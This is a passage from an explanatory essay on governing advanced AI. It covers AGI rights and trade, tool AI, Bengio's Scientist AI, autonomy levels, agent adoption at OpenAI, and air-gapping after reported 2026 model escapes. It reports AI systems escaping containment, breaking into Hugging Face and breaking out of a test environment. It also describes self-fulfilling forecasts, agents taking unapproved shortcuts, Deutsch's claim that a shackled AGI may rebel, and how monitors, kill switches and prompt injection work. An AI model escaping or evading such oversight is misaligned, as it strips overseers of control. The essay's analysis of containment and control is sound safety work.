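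Comparative advantage also compares trading only with not trading, but an AGI may be able to take what it wants. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* points out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once people had cars, or lead Europeans to leave Native Americans their land. If a farmer's work is worth $10 a day to an AGI and her field is worth $50 a day, the AGI gains more by taking the field than by hiring her. Filan raised the possibility that wages would be too low to live on, and Salib agreed that this could happen. Salib also accepted that if both sides could see trade ending in the near future, they would probably fight now.

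Salib and Goldstein reply that fighting over resources destroys some of them. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each side would then get 40 per cent of the total on average by fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. But the terms get worse for people as the AGI gets stronger. If its chance of winning were 95 per cent, it would get 76 per cent on average by fighting, so people could keep at most 24 per cent by agreement. People might still live comfortably on that share if the total had grown enough.

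Salib and Goldstein argue that rights also make the bargains easier to enforce, because a court can fine an AGI that owns property, while an AGI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, and would not let an AGI copy itself freely or keep its affairs private. For an AGI strong enough to ignore the courts, they suggest other deterrents, such as an off switch that works some of the time or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips. They accept that rights would do nothing against an AGI so powerful that it had nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade.

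Rights could also help an AGI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on computers and research. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a war delayed in this way could be far worse for people, who would have no hope of winning it. But in their model war is almost certain without rights, so they think rights, if they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This argument is only as convincing as its assumption that war is the default. If people could have kept control of the AGI for another ten years without granting it rights, then granting them would have brought the danger closer.

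### A servant or a trading partner

Salib and Goldstein recommend freedom as a way to avoid a war, but they don't show that a free AGI is more useful than an obedient one. In their figures, people get 3,500 from an AGI that obeys them and 3,000 from one they leave alone. They also say that people would lose out by giving rights to AIs too weak to threaten anyone, because people could otherwise keep everything those AIs produce. On this argument, freedom makes an AGI more useful mainly when people couldn't have kept it obedient.

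A free AGI could serve people by adopting their goals as its own, or it could merely benefit them, as a trading partner does. When a man needs to get to hospital, his daughter might drive him or he might take a taxi, and he arrives either way. But the taxi driver will want to be paid, and may prefer a passenger going to the airport.

How much people gain from a trading partner depends on the price. In the honest sale above, the buyer pays 3 for goods worth 6 to them and is left with 3. The buyer could pay up to 5 without being worse off than if there were no trade. An AGI that was the only seller of a cancer cure could charge nearly the most its customers would pay, leaving them barely better off. People with nothing to sell would get no cure unless somebody else paid.

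Trade partly answers the complaint about waste, however. If an AGI rents a data centre for a month and uses it to name grains of sand, the owner receives the rent and presumably thought the deal was worth it, though the neighbours may pay more for electricity. The AGI's maker might also see little reason to spend billions on a machine that could leave. Salib suggests that the AGI could owe its maker a share of its revenue up to some limit, which might be enough to keep investors interested.

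### Whether confinement would wrong an AGI

Deutsch thinks that making an AGI obey would be wrong as well as foolish. He writes that creating one that couldn't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who couldn't choose their own path, and that such an AGI would be "morally entitled to rebel". Siskin's summary of one of Deutsch's talks, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, describes any attempt to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery. But Deutsch does not extend this to the AI of 2019. He saw nothing immoral in giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because he thought it was a different kind of thing from an AGI and couldn't be harmed in this way.

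The moral objection depends on the AGI having interests, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. Some think any conscious being qualifies, others that it must also feel pleasure or pain, and others that having goals is enough. Salib and Goldstein add that there is no agreed theory of consciousness to apply to a machine. Deutsch avoids the problem by counting anything that can create explanations as a person. But the ability to create explanations doesn't obviously show that a machine cares whether it is confined.

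The objection also assumes that confinement would harm the AGI's interests, but that depends on what the AGI wants. One that cared only about proving theorems might be content on a disconnected computer.

Finally, the AGI's interests would have to outweigh the danger to everyone else. States sometimes quarantine travellers who carry a dangerous infection, even though they have done nothing wrong and badly want to go home. Most people accept this if the quarantine is no longer than necessary, someone reviews it and the conditions are decent. An air gap might be justified on the same terms, though it is much harder to tell when an AGI has stopped being dangerous than when a traveller has stopped being infectious.

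The objection is stricter if it concerns rights rather than welfare. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* illustrates the difference with farm animals. A welfare reformer may campaign for pigs to have more room, while some defenders of animal rights object to using animals at all, however kindly. A welfare reformer could accept an air-gapped AGI that had plenty of computing time and a one-way supply of books and news. Someone who thought the AGI had a right to liberty would want it released unless it agreed to stay or posed a serious danger. *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving AIs the autonomy they ask for, including ownership of themselves, but says this looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

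An air gap may trouble Deutsch less than obedience training would, because it limits what an AGI can learn and do but doesn't dictate what it thinks. But it would keep the AGI out of the society that he relies on to make it decent. An air gap fits even less well with trade, since an AGI can't sell anything to people it can't reach. Salib told Filan that the rights he proposes are not really compatible with an AI that runs only on its maker's computers and only when its maker wants.

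Disconnecting critical hardware is much less of a moral problem. Even the most generous human rights don't include access to the valves at the water works, so a locked control room doesn't wrong the people who live nearby, and it wouldn't wrong an AGI either.

If confining an AGI would wrong it but leaving it unconfined would be dangerous, that is also a reason not to build one. A company could avoid this dilemma by making systems with no interests of their own, if such systems can do the work people want.

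## The case for useful AI that is not free

Many people who worry about AGI still want most of the benefits of advanced AI, and think they can have them without making the AI free. The Future of Life Institute's *pro human ai declaration* states that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and should be able to override them. This allows a good deal of delegation. For example, a traveller can let an AI system book her hotel, as long as she can still cancel the booking.

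### Leaving out one of three properties

Aguirre defines AGI as combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he thinks the danger comes from the combination. People have all three, which is why they are so effective, and a machine that matched the best of them on all three could replace them altogether. Aguirre recommends building "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable but doesn't have high levels of all three at once.

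A program can predict the shapes of proteins better than any chemist and be useless at everything else. A chatbot can discuss both tax law and tomato blight, but it responds only when prompted. Driving software acts by itself in heavy traffic, but it can't do other kinds of work. Aguirre would also let engineers combine such tools into larger systems, provided that people continue to oversee them.

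The drawbacks depend on which property is missing. Without generality, people need a separate system for each kind of job and may have none for a problem that nobody foresaw. Without autonomy, somebody has to carry out the steps. An autonomous and general system without much intelligence would get so much wrong that hardly anyone would pay for it, so in practice the choice is mostly between narrow systems and supervised ones.

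Aguirre argues that people don't need AGI for the benefits its supporters promise, because tools could transform medicine and speed up science. His argument is most convincing for problems that someone can state clearly, such as finding a molecule that blocks a certain virus. It is less convincing for replacing a company's whole accounts department, because that would need all three properties. But Aguirre doesn't consider that much of a loss, because he thinks most people don't want machines to replace them at work.

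He would use the law to make companies limit at least one of the three properties. Developers of systems that score highly on all three would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm their systems cause even if they were careful. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from strict liability. He doesn't rule out building more independent systems one day, if humanity deliberately decides to and has learned how to do it safely.

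One difficulty is that people can add autonomy later. A programmer can turn a chatbot that only answers questions into an agent, without changing the model, by giving it a web browser and writing a short program that repeatedly asks it for the next step and carries that step out. A law like Aguirre's would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how its developer built it.

### Services with a budget and an end

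Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a way to get very general abilities from limited parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Suppose a town wants a new bridge:

1. The council describes what it needs and sets a budget for computing.
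2. A design service produces several plans. Its developers trained it to make good plans, and it gets no reward for seeing one built.
3. Other services estimate the costs and look for ways in which each bridge could fall down.
4. The council picks a plan, and builders carry it out.
5. If the town needs something that no service can do, such as predicting how the bridge will affect eels, other services help engineers develop and test a new one.

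The last step makes the collection general. Drexler thought that AI could automate much of the work of developing AI, so people could keep adding new AI abilities without building a single machine that pursued its own plans across all of them. The design service has no goal that depends on its still running next week. It might still misinterpret the request and spend its budget on the wrong design, but it would then stop, and the council would have lost only that budget.

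This arrangement works only if the council makes the decisions itself. If it tells a program to accept the highest-scoring plan, pay the builders and order the next bridge, then the services and that program together form an agent, even though no single part is one. People may be tempted to do this whenever their own decisions are the slowest step. Drexler didn't claim that services would make agents harmless or stop others from building them. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated".

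### An AI that only estimates

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would remove the agency from even a very intelligent system. He and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would be a kind of oracle, a system confined to answering questions. It would look at data, come up with theories that might explain them, and work out how probable each theory is. When someone asked a question, it would combine the theories' answers:

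P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The sign Σ means adding up the results for all the theories. Suppose a doctor asks the system whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, gives the drug a 90% chance of working. A rival theory, with a probability of 0.3, gives it 20%. The system answers 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, which is 69%. If it had used only the more probable theory, it would have answered 90% and been overconfident. The doctor then decides whether to prescribe the drug.

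A system that only makes predictions could still learn to influence the world, because some predictions affect whether they come true. A bank might have a 5% chance of failing this month. If a trusted AI system announced a 97% chance, customers would rush to withdraw their money, and the chance might rise to 97%. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. If the system says 5% and is right about the odds, its expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it says 97% and thereby makes that true, its expected score is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291. Training a system to get the best score after publishing its forecasts would therefore favor the forecast that ruins the bank.

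Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this. One is to train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, so ruining a bank could never improve its score. The other is to ask only about hypothetical situations, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. The right answer is then 5%, regardless of how customers would react to it.

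The Scientist AI has three main proposed uses. Scientists could use it in their research, and AI developers could use it to help build smarter AI more safely. It could also act as a guard on an ordinary agent. Before the agent did anything important, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if that chance was above a limit set by people. The guard is proposed on the assumption that people will build agents anyway. It would have to recognise harm that a clever agent may have disguised, so it would probably need to be about as capable as the agent.

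### How much control to hand over

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, take a position between banning agents and setting them free. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by what the AI model decides. The examples in the table are for an imaginary shop that uses AI to handle complaints.

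| Level | What the model decides | What it might do with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarise the email for a clerk |
| Router | Which of several set paths to follow | Send the email to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which function to use, and with what inputs | Look up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Check the order, contact the courier and issue a refund |
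| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Write and start using a new refund system |

Mitchell and colleagues object to the highest level of autonomy, which they define as a system's ability to write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, though how much better depends on the task and on what the people involved actually do.

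The levels are useful because people can check them by looking at how the program works, without guessing at the model's goals. But they measure only how freely a system can pursue a goal, and a fully free AGI would also choose its goals. A coding agent that writes its own software to fix a bug may be near the top of the table, even though its user chose the task. The levels also don't measure how much harm a system could do. A router that sends emergency calls to the police or the fire brigade could do more harm than a fully autonomous agent that organizes someone's holiday photos.

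For systems that write code, the line that Mitchell and her colleagues draw at "beyond predefined constraints" depends on containment holding. Programmers now routinely let agents write and run code, often in a sandbox. An agent stays below the top level while the sandbox holds, but if it finds a way out, it reaches that level without anyone having decided to let it.

### Whether agents will win anyway

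The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case against relying on tool AIs in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that tools, which only compute and leave people to act, will be less intelligent, less efficient and worth less money than agents, which act for themselves. He expected companies and countries to choose agents because their rivals did.

Suppose a job takes 200 steps of two seconds each, and a person needs a minute to approve each step. An agent working alone finishes in under seven minutes, while one that needs approval for every step takes nearly three and a half hours. If the person approves only the plan at the start and the result at the end, the job takes less than nine minutes. Most of the time saved comes from not having to approve the trivial steps, so people can keep control of the important ones with little delay if they know in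 advance which ones those are.

Branwen's point about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can act. An agent can pick the experiment that would teach it most, or decide which problems deserve more thought, while a tool can use only the data it is given. Someone who moves to Lyon will usually learn French faster than someone who stays at home with a textbook, because she can ask about whatever puzzles her. But today's agents still get much of their knowledge without acting in the world, by learning to predict text that people have already written. Further training makes them better at using that knowledge. An agent is therefore partly built from a tool, so the two are not simply alternatives.

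A tool might also recommend putting itself in charge. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a planning system for the best way to reach a goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the system itself, which may be cleverer than anyone on the staff, so the best plan might be to give it control. The system could suggest this without any ambition, just by answering the question. The owner could refuse, but might be less willing to if the business were losing customers to a rival.

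*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* replies that this sort of danger isn't special to tools. If people knew how to build a safe AGI, someone could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one, whether or not its parts were tools. This is a fair defence of research on tools, but it doesn't help much with competition, because a safe design only prevents harm from the systems that use it.

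The web page *Aren't AIs just tools?* goes further and questions whether developers can choose to make only tools. It says AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies are trying to build agents anyway because users want them. If so, a company could set out to build a tool and end up with something else. One of the page's examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model showed striking initiative, but on a task that people had set.

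### What OpenAI's agents finish

Branwen was largely right that people would want agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the coding agents used by its own researchers completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

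The researchers clearly value the agents. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but few people would probably give that answer about a tool they could easily do without.

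Competition may also push companies to use AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, so the cause is uncertain. But if METR is right, a company that refused to use agents would soon fall behind, as Branwen predicted.

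None of this is evidence of demand for a free AGI. The researchers chose the tasks, and they could stop the agents or throw the work away. They also complained about the agents' research judgement, roughly the ability to tell what is worth doing. The agents were therefore least convincing at something a free AGI would do for itself. Their judgement may improve. The people OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important ideas for Astra's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in ideas. If the agents' judgement becomes better than the researchers', OpenAI will have a commercial reason to let the agents choose more of the projects.

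Work that an AI finishes unaided may also need checking. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and a failed attempt saves no time. With a 46% chance of success, handing the task over saves 83 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if giving instructions and checking the result take less time than that. At March's success rate of 23%, the limit would have been 41 minutes. Checking can matter even when the work looks finished. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error.

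An AI agent can be useful without much freedom. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which the company's AI model, Claude, found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did nearly all the work but left the risky decision to the engineer.

### Giving up instead of breaking the rules

Microsoft has tried to write limits of this kind into rules for its own models. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the company released a draft for public comment on 14 September. The draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy, and finishing the task. Models must accept being shut down. If a model can't do a job within the rules, it must fail rather than find a way around them.

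The rules fit Microsoft AI's broader aims. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the company says it wants very advanced systems that concentrate on particular problems, and not "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". In Aguirre's terms, it plans to limit both generality and autonomy. It still builds agents, and one of its current models is a coding agent. The draft code would let such a model decide how to fix a bug, but not whether to obey an instruction to stop.

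Microsoft's rule about failing addresses the weakness that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found in their workplace experiment, where agents took more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked. Under the rule, an agent that runs short of computing credits should report this and leave the job unfinished rather than take another team's credits without the finance department's approval.

Whether a model would do this depends on its training. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it to train its models. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model trying to follow the rule could also misjudge what counts as going around it, since office rules are often vague and people often bend them.

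Obedience can also slow work down. If the finance department is closed for the weekend, the job waits until Monday, while a competitor whose agent took the credits without approval finishes on Saturday. A two-day delay hardly matters for most jobs. When it does, the company can give the agent a larger budget in advance or pay someone to be on call.

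## The case for disconnecting advanced AI from outside networks

Microsoft's rules protect people only if training makes a model follow them, and a guard like Bengio's Scientist AI helps only if it recognises harm in time. A barrier between an AI system and outside networks depends on neither. It restricts the system whether its goals are harmful or it would cause harm by accident, and its operators don't have to work out which.

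### Safety without knowing what the AI wants

People can try to keep an AI system from doing harm by giving it good values, watching it and stepping in, or limiting what it can access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sorts the company's safeguards in much the same way, into alignment, monitoring and security measures.

Nobody can yet guarantee that training has given a model the values its developers intended. People also can't reliably read a model's values from its inner workings, or infer them from good behaviour, since a system with bad aims might behave well during testing. But a computer with no route to the internet can't send anything over it, whatever the values of the system it runs. The argument for disconnection is that until people can check an AI system's values, they should rely mainly on limiting what it can reach.

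Anthropic draws a similar distinction on its engineering blog between training and filters, which shape what an agent tends to do, and boundaries, which limit what it can do. If passwords never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whether the threat comes from a careless user, an attacker or a model that has found a "creative" path.

An AI's tendency to resist attacks is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. On one benchmark, single attempts succeeded against an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of the time. That is a strong defence against one attempt, but if every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). More attempts would not help the attacker steal a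 password that isn't on the computer.

How well a barrier contains an AI system may well depend on the system's abilities, though not on its values. In AISN's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, expects that robust containment will probably take years of work on computer security, because AI capabilities are advancing much faster. This is a reason to prefer disconnection to a more sophisticated sandbox, since a developer can unplug a cable today.

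The argument is strongest for models still in training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that such models may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Even a developer with excellent methods for giving models good values could therefore want a barrier for the months before those methods have taken effect.

### From AGI containers to an open letter

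When Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* in 2016, no AI system came close to needing the container they had in mind. They wanted developers to be able to test an AGI safely without knowing its motives or abilities. Developers would need tests to find out whether an AGI was dangerous, but a dangerous AGI could do harm during the tests. A container would let developers test the system before deciding how far to trust it.

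The same three researchers followed this in 2017 with guidelines for building sandbox software for programs at every level of intelligence. They wanted the software to guard against leaks, cyberattacks from inside the container, and attempts to manipulate the staff. The 2025 Guillotine proposal, by three other computer scientists, outlined hardware and software designed to isolate dangerous AI models.

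Disconnecting advanced AI from outside networks became urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, as saying that air-gapping "isn't optional anymore" for tests of such agents, because they will look for weaknesses in each layer of restrictions.

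Security firms have a financial interest in recommending more security, but in October a large group of scientists, most of them at universities, made a similar recommendation.

### What the scientists asked for

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) appeared on 13 October with 420 signatories. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and many computer security specialists, such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. Reuters counted signatories from 34 countries. Besides the United States, Canada and much of Europe, they work in countries including Argentina, Chile, China, India and Singapore.

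Nearly 70 of the letter's signatories are Canadian (Riehl, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). The signatories include Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, a member of the Canadian prime minister's AI advisory council (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). Another signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the group wrote the letter after talking with people in both AI and computer security.

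Their recommendations apply to "cyber-capable" models, meaning those that can carry out cyberattacks. They want organisations that develop, deploy or test these models to adopt strong containment immediately and to "initially default to airgapping". They also call for an international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, to standardise good practice and record containment failures. Organisations would have to report any security incident involving such a failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

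As the word "initially" indicates, the signatories treat the air gap as a starting point. They want the new body to standardise methods for giving a model more access to the outside world, including the internet. They think the range of actions an online model's container permits should depend on how well people can predict that those actions won't cause a security failure. A company following that principle might let a well-understood model read any website but not fill in forms, and give a new model no connection at all. The signatories don't say how good the predictions would have to be.

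Reuters reports that the scientists also called for independent oversight and argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough. The letter's recommendations contain neither phrase and mention no inspectors or penalties. Reuters' reading is reasonable, because a duty to report failures to an outside body is a mandatory form of oversight, though it takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

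Outsiders need access to a model to test it before then, and governments can block that access. Until 11 October, the US government stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI, early access to their models.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board". According to Riehl, it would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and provide for incident reports. That goes further than the letter, whose signatories don't ask for a body that could stop a release.

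The recommendation to air-gap by default is hard to apply to organisations that deploy models. A company can't serve online customers from a disconnected computer. The models best at writing software are often also good at finding flaws in it, so if the default covered every cyber-capable model, companies would have to take some of their most popular products offline. The signatories discuss internet-connected models separately, so they probably expect many to stay online. The recommendation makes most sense for training and testing, where OpenAI has begun to follow it.

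### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI started restricting its research computers well before the letter. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models there in any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also added controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or the company's other networks.

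In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. OpenAI wrote that meeting new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

These measures didn't prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

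On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had moved the training of its most advanced models offline. The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A model can read a shop's saved pages, but it can't order anything or attack the shop's computers. However, the copy goes out of date, and practising on it may prepare a model less well for the real web.

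*OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that people at AI laboratories had, until recently, described cutting off the internet as nearly infeasible. Less than five weeks after the September escape, OpenAI announced that it had cut off the internet. The change was feasible for a very rich company, but a small laboratory might struggle to build and store its own copy of the web.

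OpenAI also changed how it stops a model, in case the barrier fails, and described the new procedure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which cuts off the models' output within 35 seconds.

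The time before anyone gives the order may matter more than the 35 seconds. Under rules it published in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent that takes a step every two seconds could take 1,800 steps in that hour, compared with 17 in 35 seconds. The automatic stop avoids this wait when a model reaches the internet, provided that the monitoring works, while a barrier can keep the model off the internet even if nobody is paying attention.

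Monitoring also takes continuous computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much as the models being monitored, so a company that ran models on 50,000 processors would need the equivalent of 10,000 more. Disconnection requires no extra processors, though the company still has to build the offline copy and keep it up to date.

OpenAI's arrangement meets the letter's definition of an air gap, but an engineer would also ask whether the training computers can reach the company's other networks. OpenAI presumably wouldn't need an automatic stop for models that found a route to the internet if it were certain that none existed. The change applies to research, not to the released models that customers use.

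Anthropic has described a milder arrangement for its coding agent, Claude Code. It supplies a ready-made container where the agent can run unattended, which can save a great deal of time because nobody has to approve each step. If the agent breaks some of the software inside, the user can rebuild the container. Anthropic observes that tight boundaries let people relax their oversight, so restricting what an agent can reach can give it more freedom in how it works. But the container isn't an air gap, because the agent needs a connection to the servers where the model runs.

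None of these arrangements settles when a developer may safely reconnect a model. One possible answer is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators already expect safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. A developer could use the same kind of document to justify reconnecting a model, and outsiders could check the reasoning.

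### Whether the incidents were just bad engineering

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. Reuters reports that he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of a threat to humanity's survival.

LeCun's diagnosis is itself a reason for better containment. The signatories accept that people can see the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", but reply that developers need both stronger sandboxes and models that behave predictably.

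The two sides could still disagree about how much containment is enough. If the failures were ordinary mistakes, a company could repair its sandbox and keep the internet connection. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is difficult, because it spent part of the summer strengthening its research environments and a model still got out in September. LeCun could reply that the repairs were poor engineering too. But if a leading AI company can make such mistakes twice in three months, that is a good reason to choose isolation, which leaves fewer things to get wrong, even for people who don't believe that AI threatens humanity's survival.

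### Existing law and voluntary promises

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Officials can use an existing law immediately, while governments might take years to agree on an international body. But the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market, so how far it applies inside a company's laboratory depends partly on how regulators and courts read that exemption. European law also has less power over laboratories outside Europe that don't offer their models there.

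The United States has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House agreement that Landymore calls the "Accord on Super Intelligence". They agreed to safety measures, but there is no formal way to enforce them.

Voluntary measures have some advantages. Developers know their own systems better than officials do, and a rule written for last year's sandbox might require the wrong thing. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day before the letter, that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It wants to help the industry work out good practice, which could later inform formal standards. OpenAI's move to offline training is evidence that a company can make a large change quickly without waiting for an international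 body.

But isolation puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage, while many of the benefits go to other people. Suppose that training offline delays each new model by a month. A company with a three-week lead over its nearest rival would lose that lead if it went offline alone. If both had to go offline, the leader would stay three weeks ahead. A company might therefore support a common rule and still be reluctant to act first. The accord does little to reassure such a company, because nobody can enforce it against a rival.

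When a model escapes, its developer may be the only one who knows how it happened, and other companies can't fix the same weakness until they hear about it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all voluntarily disclosed incidents in 2026, but outsiders can't tell how many incidents a company has kept secret. Requiring companies to report incidents would help even if the signatories are wrong about air gaps.

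### Other people's models

Isolating one company's models does not address the risk from models built by others. OpenAI's August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become much more common within months as models around the world improve. It calls for a worldwide effort to strengthen the defences of hospitals, water treatment plants and other services, but does not propose disconnecting the models. It also notes that AI is already helping defenders fix old weaknesses.

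The two letters are compatible, because defenders can improve their security while developers keep their models contained. A developer could also keep its unfinished models offline while defenders use finished ones that are safe enough to connect. But even if every signatory of the White House accord trained its models offline, a water plant with an internet connection would still be exposed to everyone who hadn't signed.

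## The case for keeping AI away from power, water and weapons hardware

Disconnecting critical hardware can protect it from every AI system, whoever built it. A utility can also do this without waiting for an AI company or a foreign government to agree.

The case for this protection is especially strong for physical equipment because damage to it is hard to undo. Unlike bank records, which can be restored from a backup, contaminated water can't be recalled once people have drunk it.

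If power equipment were disconnected from AI, a free AGI couldn't switch off a hospital's supply to get more electricity for itself. It could still waste resources, for example by buying 100 megawatts like any other customer and using them to name grains of sand.

Attackers already use AI against this kind of equipment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports that three US agencies warned on 18 August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to study a common type of Siemens industrial controller and prepare attacks on it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* mentions an attack on American water systems with a script that AI had apparently written. Both reports describe people using AI, so they aren't evidence that an AI system would choose such targets itself,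 but they do suggest that AI-generated code can reach the equipment.

### How operational technology works

Operational technology consists largely of loops. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator opens a valve or starts a motor to reduce the difference. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. The controller is often a small, rugged computer that runs the same short program many times a second and doesn't need the internet to do so.

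A water plant's chlorine supply is a good example. With illustrative numbers, it might work like this:

1. The plant treats 400,000 litres of water an hour. A pump adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre, or 800 grams an hour.
2. Germs and dirt in the water use up 1.2 milligrams per litre. The remaining 0.8 protects the water on its way through the pipes.
3. Half an hour downstream, a sensor measures the remaining chlorine, and the controller compares it with a target of 0.8.
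4. A storm washes mud into the river, and the dirtier water uses up 1.8 milligrams. The sensor finds only 0.2 left, so the controller adds the missing 0.6. The dose is now 2.6 milligrams per litre, or 1,040 grams an hour.

Because of the half-hour delay, 200,000 litres of poorly protected water have already gone past by the time the sensor detects the storm. The controller must also wait for each correction to reach the sensor before making another. If it added another 0.6 every ten minutes until the reading recovered, the dose would reach 3.8 before the first correction showed up.

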